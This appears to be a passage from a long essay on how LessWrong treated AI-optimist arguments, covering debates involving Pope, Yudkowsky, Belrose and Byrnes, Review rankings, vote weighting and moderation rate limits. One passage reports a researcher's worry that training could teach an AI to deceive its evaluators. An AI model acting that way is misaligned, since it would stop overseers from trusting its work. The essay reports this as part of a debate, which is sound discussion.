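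Yudkowsky's short comment nevertheless got a high score. One reader could not see why it was a good comment and wondered whether people had upvoted it only to make it visible. Another user answered that comments by people with a lot of karma start with a higher score, but that can explain only the first few points. The visibility theory is more convincing, because many people wanted to see the founder's exchange with a critic whether or not they liked his tone. The score therefore doesn't show how many readers approved of the reply.

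Gray, rather than Yudkowsky, answered Pope's essay in detail, in more than a dozen separate comments. Gray conceded some points. Pope had caught Yudkowsky wrongly assuming that one method of generating images could not have worked on the first try, and Gray agreed that this counted against Yudkowsky. Gray also found gaps in Pope's argument. Pope had written that the lesson of humans' taste for ice cream was simply not to reward an AI for bad actions, and Gray asked whether he was just proposing to use the correct reward, which is a large part of the problem. Pope too had trouble keeping up with everyone who wanted a reply. He answered some of Gray's comments and later announced that he would try to get to the rest within about two weeks. According to a user who looked into the dispute months later, Yudkowsky had called Gray's answers "pretty decent".

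Alexander Turner started another long discussion under the essay by quoting posts from 2008 in which, as Turner read them, Yudkowsky had wrongly dismissed neural networks. Others replied that Yudkowsky had rejected only the lazy argument that a network must become intelligent because it resembles a brain. Turner kept most of his criticism but edited his comment to make clear which claims were his own interpretation.

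The user who reported Yudkowsky's remark about Gray at first thought Yudkowsky had not engaged seriously with Pope, but ended up unsure. The user had set aside time to understand Pope's arguments and failed. In the exchanges that were easier to follow, Pope sometimes misread simple things Yudkowsky had said, which made busy people less willing to work through Pope's harder arguments. Yudkowsky did not take the time to work out what Pope meant when Pope worded things loosely. The two had also argued on Twitter, at least once at some length, so the LessWrong thread is not a complete record.

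### Replies to the essay on evolution

Pope's next essay, "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn", attracted strong comments when it appeared in April 2023, including one from Steven Byrnes. After it won first prize in Open Philanthropy's contest, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes weekly roundups of AI news, and Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, each wrote a full-length rebuttal. Both gave the prize as a reason for responding.

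Mowshowitz quoted long passages and answered them one at a time. Pope had set aside the human leap on the grounds that culture caused it and had no counterpart in AI. Mowshowitz objected that this reasoning would rule out almost every historical comparison. He also thought that an AI able to do AI research could produce a comparable leap, and that Pope had assumed without saying so that alignment is easy. But he credited Pope with some good distinctions, including details he had not considered himself.

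Pope replied that Mowshowitz had greatly misunderstood him, in a comment longer than the post it answered. He explained his main claim in terms of probability. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Soares, whose prediction Pope was disputing, believed that learning systems in general tend to make sudden leaps. As Pope described this view, the human leap had a probability of about 1 if this tendency existed and about 0 if it did not, which would make the leap very strong evidence for the tendency. Pope thought the probability was about 1 in both cases, because culture would have produced the leap even without such a tendency, so the leap supported neither side. He added that Mowshowitz had taken narrow arguments about particular ways AI might speed up and read them as a general case that alignment is easy.

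Mowshowitz accepted that he had read one of Pope's statements too strongly, and apologized for misreading another passage. He still thought that human history was evidence about AI, and he defended his impression that much of the essay argued for easy alignment. He promised to read further replies but to keep his own short, because the discussion could otherwise take up unlimited time. As in the exchange with Yudkowsky, one person had misread the other, but this time both continued the discussion and their actual disagreement became clearer.

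Kulveit concentrated on the biology. He considered Pope's claim that animals' learning died with them somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". Young animals imitate their parents, for example, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. If animals could already pass on learning, the ability to pass on more of it might not explain the leap in human abilities. Culture could instead have started a second, faster kind of evolution, and Kulveit argued that nobody understands what happened well enough to rule out a similar surprise with AI. He shared Pope's distrust of people who draw strong conclusions from human evolution, but objected that Pope had drawn one as well.

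Some readers disagreed with Kulveit's criticism. One user argued that without language, none of Kulveit's examples could pass on much general knowledge. Another noted that Neanderthal stone tools hardly changed in about 500,000 years, which suggests that modern humans were unusual in how much they could hand down. A supporter of Kulveit said that one of his comments in the discussion had received many disagreement votes.

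### Replies to "AI is easy to control"

On 1 December 2023, Byrnes responded on LessWrong to Pope and Belrose's essay with *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, which he presented as a discussion of a few important disagreements, not a full rebuttal. He expects future AI to work more like a brain and learn continuously. Developers might test such a system thoroughly, but it would keep changing slightly as it learned. It could also reach new ideas just by thinking, so controlling what it sees would give developers less control than Pope and Belrose supposed.

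Belrose answered point by point, denying that the essay applied only to systems like today's chatbots. She said developers could include continuous learning in their experiments, and could interrupt an AI's reasoning, make it explain itself or return it to an earlier state. She called one of Byrnes's arguments "pretty weak" but acknowledged that this part of the dispute might come down to differing intuitions.

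The votes on her reply are relevant to the later complaint that she faced a "wall of downvotes". In the Alignment Forum's copy of the thread, her comment had 18 karma and an agreement score of −57, while a comment by the researcher Sam Marks had 22 karma and an agreement score of 14. Alignment Forum voters valued the two comments almost equally, but the people who cast agreement votes strongly disagreed with hers. About seven strong votes from long-term users could produce a score of −57, so it doesn't necessarily reflect the views of many people. Karma on LessWrong itself may have been different. Still, an author who saw a score of −57 after writing a careful reply could easily have felt unwelcome.

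Marks's comment, written about the original essay, began by agreeing that developers have several advantages in shaping an AI that parents lack with a child, and that evolution is a misleading analogy in many respects. He worried that training rewards an AI for producing work that looks good to its evaluators, which could teach it to deceive them. He also suspected that Pope and Belrose had in mind systems not much smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, corrected him by quoting their argument that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next. Greenblatt thought this argument worked only if each generation could make the next reliably share its goals, and that using the next one's labour while keeping it from causing a catastrophe would not be enough. Marks agreed, guessed that this step was his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose, and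 asked them to defend it in the longer document they had promised.

Soares's response, posted the next day, was much less careful. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he said he had only skimmed the essay after a friend asked for his opinion. He still made a serious argument about timing. He thought researchers could probably work out what is going on inside an AI, but would learn how to make it more capable before they learned how to align it. He also accused the essay of confusing an AI that knows what people want with one that cares. Overall, he was "unimpressed". Voters on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the same post a score of −17, even though Soares was a leading pessimist.

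Pope replied that he, in turn, had only skimmed Soares's response. He and Belrose had called AIs "white boxes" to mean that developers can directly adjust a network during training, even if nobody understands how it works inside, but Soares had taken the phrase as a claim about understanding. Pope and Belrose had also argued that human values are easy for an AI to learn and act on, so it would be aligned before it became powerful enough to destroy civilization. Pope asked Soares to read the essay properly or not engage, and complained that Soares had been rude. Pope had reason to be annoyed, since the essay's case for control did not rest on the understanding Soares thought was missing. But his corrections did not answer Soares's worry that capabilities would advance first.

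One reader was sad to see such contempt between the people who disagreed most, because hundreds of people, including the reader, were basing career decisions on these arguments. The reader wanted a dialogue between someone with Soares's beliefs and someone with Belrose's. Belrose said she was willing to have one with Soares, and that she, Pope and others were working on posts that would address the pessimists' arguments more directly. Another participant reported that Pope and Belrose had already led some acquaintances to reconsider and become more optimistic.

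On 7 December, MikhailSamin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, limited the discussion to AI powerful enough either to solve alignment completely or to kill everyone. Pessimists fear this kind of system most, and evidence from existing models is hardest to apply to it.

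## How the annual Reviews ranked optimist posts

Karma mostly reflects what readers thought of a post in its first few days. Once a year, LessWrong asks its users to revisit posts that are at least a year old and rank the ones that proved useful. The site displays the top 50 from each year on its Best of LessWrong page, which keeps bringing them new readers. An unpopular argument that later looked sound should do better in this vote than it did when it first appeared.

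Posts by partial critics took third, fourth and fifth place in the Review of 2022's posts. In the Review of 2023's posts, Pope's two essays came 87th and 127th, and no post by Barnett or any other optimist named so far reached the top 50.

LessWrong users vote on a year's posts after a long delay, which lets fads die down. They voted on posts from 2022 in January 2024, and LessWrong published the results for 2023 posts on 6 February 2025. Pope's essay on evolution, from April 2023, was nearly two years old when voters ranked it. The delay also gives critics time to reply and supporters time to leave. Belrose and Pope had opened their own website before either final vote, and by early 2025 some optimists had left the forum, so they were less likely to vote or to defend their own posts.

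### From nomination to final vote

*The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023) describes three stages. Users cast preliminary votes for two weeks, and a post needs two of these votes to continue. For the next four weeks, users write reviews, which are comments that assess a post with hindsight, and any post without a review drops out. Users then vote on the remaining posts for two weeks.

A vote of 1 means that a post was good, 4 that it was quite important, and 9 that it was a crucial piece of intellectual progress. Users can also vote against a post. Each voter has 500 points. Each extra unit of strength takes one point more than the last, so a vote of 4 takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points and a vote of 9 takes 45. A voter can therefore cast eleven votes of 9, with a combined strength of 99, or 500 votes of 1, with a combined strength of 500. If a voter uses more than 500 points, the system weakens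 all their votes in proportion.

Voters therefore have the most effect when they spread their votes over many posts. One user worried that people who read LessWrong only for AI, or only for everything else, could give +1 to 250 posts of the kind they liked and −1 to 250 of the other kind. Readers could vote the same way against optimist posts, although there is no sign that anyone did.

Most voters came nowhere near the points limit. In the 2023 Review, 408 people voted, but only 161 cast the six votes the organizers had asked for. Even five votes of 9 would have used just 225 points. With so few votes per person, a handful of people can decide the rank of a post well down the list, so the difference between 87th and 127th may not mean much.

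### Whose votes counted for more

In the Review of 2022's posts, a vote from someone with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as anyone else's. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 121 of the 333 voters were in that group, and they cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes. If their votes were about as strong as other people's before the tripling, it raised their share of the result from 56% to about 79%. The 24 voters with over 10,000 karma cast an average of 34 votes each, compared with about ten for those below 1,000.

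The organizer of the next Review disliked the jump at 1,000 karma. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* explains that the jump gave too much power to people who had just passed that threshold and too little to those who had shown good judgment for much longer. LessWrong instead multiplied each Review vote by the weight of the voter's strong karma vote.

The change could reverse a result. Suppose ten newer users with just under 1,000 karma and strong votes worth 5 each give post A a vote of 4, while five long-term users with strong votes worth 9 each give post B a vote of 4. Without weighting, A wins by 40 to 20. Under the 2022 rule, B's votes count triple, so B wins by 60 to 40. Under the 2023 rule, A gets 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 and B gets 5 × 4 × 9 = 180, so A wins. If B's five supporters had the heaviest strong votes on the site, worth 14 each, B would win by 280 to 200.

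The new rule was more equal for voters near the 1,000-karma line, but harsher on those with hardly any karma, because their strong votes count for very little. Either rule could hurt an optimist's post only if established users liked it less than newer users did. That is plausible, because established users earned their karma from the forum's existing readers, but the published rankings don't show how each post would have placed without the weights.

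The rules on who could vote may have mattered as much. Only people who had registered before January 2022 could vote on the posts of 2022, and the cutoff for the posts of 2023 was January 2023. Nobody who joined in the rush of interest after ChatGPT's first month could vote in either Review. Those newcomers could give karma to Pope's essays in the spring of 2023, and some presumably did. The rules also excluded newcomers who had joined because Yudkowsky frightened them.

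### Places for the posts of 2022

The table shows where the posts most relevant to the dispute ranked. LessWrong's published lists count from zero, so each rank here is one higher than the number in those lists.

| Year of post | Place | Author and post | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | Yudkowsky, "AGI Ruin" | pessimist |
| 2022 | 2 | Yudkowsky, "Death With Dignity" | pessimist |
| 2022 | 3 | Christiano, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | partial critic |
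| 2022 | 5 | Turner, "Reward is not the optimization target" | partial critic |
| 2022 | 13 | Turner, "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems" | partial critic |
| 2022 | 14 | Soares, "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge" | pessimist |
| 2022 | 18 | Grace, "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" | partial critic |
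| 2022 | 49 | Pope and Turner, "The shard theory of human values" | optimist and partial critic |
| 2022 | 117 | Soares, "Contra shard theory" | pessimist |
| 2023 | 6 | Yudkowsky, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" | pessimist |
| 2023 | 22 | Soares, "Deep Deceptiveness" | pessimist |
| 2023 | 43 | Christiano, "My views on 'doom'" | partial critic |
| 2023 | 55 | Byrnes, "Thoughts on 'AI is easy to control'" | pessimist |
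| 2023 | 63 | Barnett, "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" | optimist about sudden catastrophe |
| 2023 | 87 | Pope, "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" | optimist |
| 2023 | 98 | 1a3orn, "Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM" | partial critic |
| 2023 | 127 | Pope, "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" | optimist |
| 2023 | 159 | 1a3orn, "Giant (In)scrutable Matrices" | partial critic |

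Christiano's post placed about where its karma would predict in the Review, and Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" placed higher. In an archive count made after the Review had begun, Christiano's post ranked 2nd for its year by karma and Turner's ranked 18th. Christiano's finished 3rd in the Review and Turner's finished 5th. Two of Yudkowsky's posts rose further. "Death With Dignity" went from 25th by karma to 2nd in the Review, and "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects", his checklist for companies trying to build AGI, went from 34th to 6th.

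Katja Grace wrote two of the ranked posts, so comparing them holds the author constant. "Let's think about slowing down AI", which treats the danger as a reason to consider going slower, came 4th, and her survey of gaps in the argument for catastrophe came 18th. Voters may have preferred alarm to doubt, or they may have found the first post more original. The first post also had more karma, 551 against 371, so the Review vote matched a preference that ordinary readers had already shown.

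Written reviews barely changed the order of the leading posts on this dispute. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed Christiano's post 4th and Turner's 5th after the preliminary vote, and they finished 3rd and 5th. Posts near the top could still fall, however. "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus about what language models are, dropped from 3rd to 15th after drawing more reviews than any of the other leaders.

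Pope and Turner's shard theory also ranked fairly well. Their main post on it came 49th, and another post they wrote together, on what human minds can teach researchers about alignment, came 44th. Soares's critique of shard theory came 117th. Jacob Cannell's proposal to raise AI systems in sealed simulated worlds, "LOVE in a simbox is all you need", came 114th, while a post giving a critic's view of Cannell's ideas on AI safety came 130th. Voters don't seem to have always ranked optimistic ideas below criticism of them.

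### Places for the posts of 2023

The gap was wider a year later. Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs came 6th. Barnett's post about GPT-4 and human values came 63rd, the highest rank for any optimist, though he counts as an optimist only under the narrower meaning of doom. Pope's reply to the Yudkowsky podcast came 87th, 32 places below Steven Byrnes's critical answer to Pope and Belrose, which came 55th. These two posts are one of the fairer comparisons available.

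Posts by partial critics also fell in the rankings. Christiano's estimates of the chance of disaster came 43rd. Grace's "We don't trade with ants", which questions a popular comparison between how people treat ants and how advanced AI would treat people, came 41st. 1a3orn's two posts came 98th and 159th. Both disputed particular claims of Yudkowsky's, as Christiano had the year before, but 1a3orn was much less famous.

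Posts with almost the same karma as Pope's March essay, which had 364 points in one archive count, ranked very differently. "Social Dark Matter", an essay on things people hide about themselves, had 379 points and came 4th. A guide to screening embryos had 372 and came 13th. Barnett's post correcting a mistake in one of Yudkowsky's books had 377 and came 113th. "How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI", a first-person warning, had 374 and does not appear on the list. Pope's essay did worse than its karma suggested, but so did some posts unrelated to optimism and one that warned about AI.

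The same is true of Pope's April essay, with 206 points in that count. Raemon's "Feedbackloop-first Rationality", on training people to think better, had 205 and came 21st. Yudkowsky's questions about LK-99, a material that some researchers had taken for a superconductor, also had 206 and are missing from the list. Those questions were topical and had dated by 2025 in a way that Pope's argument had not, so the comparison mainly shows how poorly karma predicts a post's place in the Review and does less to explain his.

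Another possible reason is that replies tend to lose value over time, since readers need to remember the original to get much from them and some of their points concern one person's wording. Most replies in the two Reviews ranked below the posts they addressed, whichever side wrote them. The DeepMind alignment team's opinions on "AGI Ruin" came 116th, despite high karma. Jan Kulveit's rebuttal of Pope's April essay came 179th, 52 places below the essay. Both of Pope's 2023 essays were themselves replies, one to a podcast and the other to a prediction by Soares, which may partly explain why they didn't rank higher. Christiano's reply, which came 3rd, is an exception, and Byrnes's, which came 55th, is a lesser one.

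### Posts missing from the lists

Many posts missed the final vote because nobody reviewed them, so a post's absence from it doesn't necessarily mean that voters rejected the post. Of the 5,330 posts from 2022, 579 received a preliminary vote and 363 received at least two, which was enough to continue if someone also wrote a review. Only 168 of those 363 got even a short review, and the other 195 dropped out. Seven posts that reached the final vote are missing from the published list because they did not end with a positive score.

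Pope's "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI", the August 2022 post that attracted few comments, is missing from the ranking. Perhaps too few people voted for it, no one reviewed it, or it was among the seven posts with no positive score. "A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers", by Rob Bensinger and Yudkowsky, is also missing, although it had 302 points.

Eleven of the twenty posts whose karma was compared earlier are from 2023. Two of the six by optimists made the Review list, both by Pope, and none of the four by pessimists did. The missing optimist posts include Cannell's "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom", titotal's "bullseye framework" and Noosphere89's case for optimism. The missing pessimist posts include Bensinger's structured argument for expecting ruin, Soares's warning about interpretability, and "AGI in sight" by Miotti and Alfour. The eleven posts leave out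 pessimist successes such as the shutdown essay, so they can't show that the Review favoured optimists, but they do show that an optimist post's absence from the list is weak evidence of hostility.

The rules encouraged authors to review their own posts, and one self-review was enough to get a post with enough votes into the final round. An author who still visited the site in December could write one in ten minutes if nobody else had reviewed the post. Authors who had given up on LessWrong were unlikely to do so, which put optimists who had left at a disadvantage even if the remaining voters were fair.

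Belrose and Pope's "AI is easy to control" does not appear in the results of the 2023 Review, although Byrnes's reply to it does. The essay first appeared on Belrose and Pope's own site, but its absence is stranger because LessWrong had added a tool for that Review that let users nominate writing from elsewhere. Users only had to write a short review saying why the work mattered, and the organizers particularly wanted AI safety work from outside the forum.

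### What the reviews said

Voters had to skim the written reviews before they could finalize a vote, so a good review could influence a post's place. LessWrong gave prizes of $50 to $200 to 31 of the 227 reviews of 2022's posts, including a review of Turner's "Inner and outer alignment" and a review of another post on shard theory's view of the brain, "Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome". From the 2023 Review on, any review with at least 10 karma, even a critical one, appeared beside the winning post on the Best of LessWrong page.

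On December 22, 2023, many of the posts with the most votes still had no review. Christiano's was apparently one of them, since the announcement of the review phase, also titled *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, included a question about whether anyone had thoughts on Paul's thoughts on Eliezer's thoughts. Five days later, Vanessa Kosoy posted a long and mostly critical review of Christiano's post.

Kosoy called Christiano's list a reasonable starting point for understanding the two camps, though hard to follow in places because Christiano answered Yudkowsky's points without restating them. Christiano expects gradual progress, but Kosoy thought current AI lacked several abilities people have, and that adding each one could bring a spurt of progress. Kosoy also doubted Christiano's hope of controlling a powerful AI by splitting its work into small steps for people to check, because a complicated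 argument may not make sense in small pieces.

Kosoy agreed with Christiano that Yudkowsky often claims more certainty than his arguments support, and cited Yudkowsky's failed prediction that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. But Kosoy thought that uncertainty should make people more worried, just as a rocket is much more likely to explode than to turn out unusually efficient if engineers overlook something in its design. Despite this tough review, the post then rose a place in the final vote, which suggests that Review voters could value a post without expecting it to win over its critics.

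*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) is the most thorough review of the optimists' arguments. It covers a group of posts about whether AI abilities might suddenly outrun alignment, including Pope's essay on evolution.

In that essay, Pope had estimated how much learning evolution wasted before humans had culture. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. If culture saves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Pope saw no such waste in AI training, and compared evolution to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, whose explosions hold no lesson for other carmakers. Pope allowed that AI might improve very quickly for other reasons, such as by doing AI research itself.

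Byrnes agreed that evolution and AI training are too different for detailed lessons to carry over, a view he had published in 2021. He objected that Pope had explained only part of how knowledge grows. People pass on ideas, but they also select the good ones and build on them without any obvious limit. Pope had compared humans, animals and language models by how much they can pass on, which groups language models with humans. In January 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available models still relied on people to do most of the selecting and building. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, without being given new data. When AI can do that in every field, Byrnes expects the leap that Pope thought unlikely, although he would bet that it will take longer than a single training run.

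Byrnes replaced evolution with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have as many descendants as possible. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar, and tests them in Africa. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, contraception and people exploring video games instead of the countryside. Ev chose every drive with care but could not foresee what people would want after they had remade their surroundings. An AI that keeps inventing new options for itself might surprise its developers just as much.

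Byrnes also restated the optimists' case in his own words in the review. It is usually easier to know what you want than to know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one, so an AI that had learned human preferences might apply them to powers that no human has. Byrnes doubted whether those preferences would last while the AI repeatedly changed its ideas about the world. He ended up leaning pessimistic, "although who knows".

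One reader objected that Ev gave people a few crude drives, whereas AI companies train language models on millions of personal stories, court rulings and philosophy books, which describe human wishes in far more detail. Byrnes replied that the behaviour of existing models could not settle the question, because his argument was about a change they had not yet gone through. He may be right about that, but it leaves optimists with no present evidence to offer, and Pope's whole approach was to argue from what is already known about AI training.

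Byrnes could be harsh on pessimists too. He voted strongly against Soares's post "Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense", objecting that its thesis was unclear. The post ranked 175th.

### First prize and 127th place

Pope's essay on evolution had already won a prize from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In March 2023, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays that might influence the foundation's views on either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070. The foundation received 135 entries. Pope's essay shared first place and won $50,000, as Schukraft reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The other first prize went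 to an argument that interest rates show no sign of investors expecting AGI soon.

The two verdicts are closer than they sound, since 127th out of 6,264 posts is roughly the top 2%, and the two first-prize winners were the top 1.5% of the contest's entries. But few people would call 127th place an honour, and the contest's entries were presumably stronger on average than a year of forum posts.

Much of the difference probably arose because the two sets of judges were asked to reward different things. The foundation wanted challenges to its own opinions. Schukraft told readers that the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected, and that it was no surprise the winners were less worried than the foundation. The panel members' own estimates of the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%, so they were not simply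 favoring fellow optimists. Review voters were asked which posts had been important, which gave them no such reason to support an essay they found clear but wrong. Pope's post also had to compete with essays on charity work, veganism and iron deficiency.

The prize is useful mainly because it came from people who were not voting on LessWrong. It does not establish that the essay deserved a top place. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and could easily imagine another panel choosing different winners. The first prize for the essay on interest rates baffled several commenters.

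Rebuttals may have cost Pope's essay some votes, particularly Byrnes's objections in the original comments, but they don't look like the main reason it did poorly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* and Kulveit's post both appeared after the prize, and Review voters had more than a year to read them. But Mowshowitz's reply isn't on the Review list, and Kulveit's finished far below the essay. Byrnes, who disagreed with Pope, wrote that Kulveit's post "just confused me" and found Mowshowitz's too concerned with specific passages. Byrnes's own review was a more serious challenge, but he published it on 28 January 2025, nine days before the results, when many people had probably voted already. It did find readers, since the organizer thanked him for it in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.

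The mix of voters may better explain the essay's rank. With 408 people voting, and most of them casting fewer than six votes, the absence of a few admirers could lower an essay's rank by many places. One long-term user who gives a post 9, with a strong vote of 9, adds 81 points to its total, so five such users add 405. If even five of Pope's supporters like these had left by 2025, the essay could have ranked well below where the readers of 2023 would have put it. Nobody has counted how many left, and a drop for this reason would reflect who had left more than how the remaining voters treated dissent.

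Bias among the remaining voters is harder to rule out. David Wheaton's "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default", posted on LessWrong under the name DavidW, won a second prize of $37,500 in the same contest but is missing from the Review list, as are the other four winning essays. The contest's winners mostly argued for less worry, so the absence of these five could mean that LessWrong's voters undervalued optimism. It could also mean that the voters wanted something different from an essay than a foundation testing its own assumptions did. The results for the six winners don't show which explanation is right.

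Zack M. Davis's "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes: a Debate in One Act" came 15th among the posts of 2023, far above anything by Pope. This is some evidence that Review voters were willing to reward an optimistic argument. The post is an invented conversation between a believer in MIRI's standard view and a character who is much more hopeful about current methods. Davis meant it to raise the level of the debate, and was sorry that anyone had needed to write it. The hopeful character gets a full hearing, though always with a pessimist replying.

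## How moderators treated dissent: new standards and rate limits

Voters can make a post less visible, but LessWrong's moderators can reject it and limit how often its author may write. The moderators changed the rules and began to use those powers much more in April 2023, just as AI optimists were making their case. Pope had answered the Yudkowsky podcast two weeks before, and Cannell posted his own rebuttal that month.

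### Stricter standards after a rush of newcomers

At the end of March 2023, *Time* magazine published Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. LessWrong's traffic had already roughly doubled in a year. On 4 April, Raemon announced stricter standards in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023). He thought many new users had come to talk about AI and had little interest in the site's way of reasoning. Newcomers would now need some karma to vote, and other readers would not see their comments by default until a moderator approved them. Regular users seem to have liked the change. The announcement has 307 points in *LW Moderation*, LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, far more than most posts about running the site.

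Raemon compared LessWrong to a university, which does not admit everyone who applies. The forum treats some questions as more settled than the rest of the internet does, so that its users can move on to harder ones. His list of open questions included what to do about low-quality criticism, and he admitted that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism". But he thought that much of the criticism was poorly thought out or repeated points that users had already discussed many times.

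In the discussion that followed, one participant suggested that the forum should welcome challenges to its basic assumptions, but not the argument that people could simply unplug a dangerous computer. The participant said regular users had spent hundreds or thousands of hours answering that argument and a few others like it, and that newcomers who used one should go away, read the answers and come back with something different. Another participant asked how newcomers could know that an argument was new if they didn't know the old ones.

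Ruby drafted an FAQ for people whose submissions the moderators had rejected, and included the worry that the site would become an echo chamber. He called this a real risk and wrote that the team tried hard not to reject anything merely because they disagreed with it. He advised dissenters to criticize the reasons for a common view as well as the view itself, since readers are more interested in a critic who understands why they believe what they do.

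Pope's essays easily meet that standard, because he quoted Yudkowsky's claims and answered them one at a time. A post by someone who had only seen the *Time* article and thought the whole thing sounded like a cult would not meet it. A moderator wrote that this was a fairly reasonable reaction for someone new to the subject, but that so many people had already posted it that one more post added nothing. The same moderator would have been "fairly excited" to see someone disprove particular claims in "AGI Ruin". In principle, pessimists had to meet the same standard. The moderator did not strongly disagree with a recent crop of posts arguing that alignment was doomed, but complained that most of them were badly argued.

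The moderators' suggested reading for newcomers leaned towards worry about AI. It included "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's partly critical reply, but nothing by an optimist. People whose first attempt at writing about AI had fallen short were advised to read for about 16 hours and then think for about four before trying again. One moderator was "basically happy" to lose people who seemed confused and would not put in 20 hours.

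A user called Portia, who also worked in academia, objected that LessWrong's users often complained about academics ignoring them for lack of formal credentials, yet were now doing much the same to outsiders. Portia argued that newcomers might know relevant things that the regulars did not, and that explaining an assumption to a stranger is a good way to find out what is wrong with it. A moderator answered that this kind of explaining was practical only while newcomers were few. If they made up half the site, the moderator said, people who had moved past the basics would have nowhere to talk.

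Later that month, Ruby set out a rough scale of quality from 0, for spam, to 7, for the work of the best researchers. Moderators had been accepting anything at level 2 or above, meaning reasonably well written or at least earnest. They now wanted something between 2.5 and 4. Level 3 was for contributions that "don't seem that wrong or confused". Moderators can judge whether a paragraph is readable without taking a side on AI, but whether it seems wrong to them depends partly on what they already believe.

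Ruby expected to make mistakes, and compared moderation to tuning a filter, where blocking more bad writing also means blocking more good writing. In May 2023 the team opened a public section for rejected posts and comments, usually with some indication of why they were rejected. Universities and journals rarely disclose this much about what they reject. Anyone who suspected the moderators of bias could look there for posts and comments by optimists and judge whether they deserved to be rejected.

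### How the automatic limits work

A rate limit lets people stay on the site but restricts how often they can write. In April 2023 the moderators set these limits by hand. They looked at fairly new users whose last 20 comments averaged less than 1.5 karma, including their votes on their own comments. If the moderators judged a user's writing too weak, they limited that user to one comment a day. Raemon announced an automatic system on 23 June.

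The system described in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* looks at a user's total karma and at "recent karma", the sum of other people's votes on the user's last 20 posts and comments. It also counts how many different people have downvoted those 20 items, so that one angry reader can't trigger the stronger limits alone. For the harshest limit on comments, it counts only items from the past month. These were the limits on comments in January 2025:

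| Karma | Further conditions | Comments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | none | 3 a day |
| Total −1 or lower | none | 1 a day |
| Recent 1 or lower | total karma below 2,000 | 3 a day |
| Recent −1 or lower | 3 downvoters | 1 an hour |
| Recent −5 or lower | 4 downvoters | 1 a day |
| Recent −15 or lower | 4 downvoters, total karma 500 or lower | 1 every 3 days |
| Past month −30 or lower | 5 downvoters, total karma −1 or lower | 1 a week |

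Suppose other readers' votes give 19 of a user's last 20 comments a score of +1 each and the newest a score of −25. The user's recent karma is then 19 − 25 = −6. If at least four people have downvoted any of the 20 comments, the user is limited to one comment a day. Three long-term users with strong votes of 8, 8 and 9 could produce the whole −25, and the fourth downvoter could be anyone who downvoted one of the other comments.

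The user can end the limits quickly by writing something popular. If the next comment gets +9 and replaces an old +1 among the last 20 comments, recent karma rises to +2 and the limits end. If each new comment gets only +1, the total stays at −6 until the downvoted comment is no longer among the last 20. At one comment a day, that takes nearly three weeks. Most of the limits don't apply to comments on the user's own posts, and authors can switch the limits off for everyone commenting on their post.

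Posts have separate limits. A user whose recent karma or any single post falls to −15, with four downvoters, is restricted to one post a week, and the longest wait is four weeks. None of the optimist posts compared earlier scored below zero, so none could have triggered a limit. A successful post also protects its author from limits. Pope's second essay of 2023 has 214 points, so while it is among his last 20 posts and comments, the other 19 would have to total −219 to bring the total for all 20 to −5. But an author who answers many critics can write 20 comments in a few days, after which the post no longer counts.

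The 2023 rules were similar but had fewer steps. The thresholds of −1, −5 and −15 appear in early comments on the system, and Raemon told one user that the strictest limit was one comment every three days. By 2025 there was a harsher limit of one comment a week for users whose total karma was negative. Raemon had also decided that the escalating limits were restricting people they shouldn't. He added a note saying that they now apply only to users with negative karma, whom voters have in effect judged to be making the site worse. The list of thresholds does not quite match the note, since the −5 and −15 limits on comments have no such condition. If the note is right, the user in the example would not face the one-a-day limit as long as their total karma was positive.

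### One strong downvote

The user bhauth pointed out that, despite the requirement for several downvoters, one opponent in an argument could trigger a rate limit by strongly downvoting a few of bhauth's replies. Raemon partly agreed. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their comments, so the minimum may already be met before an argument starts. One person's strong downvotes can then lower the total enough to trigger the limit. Raemon looked through bhauth's recent comments and thought the system probably should not have limited bhauth.

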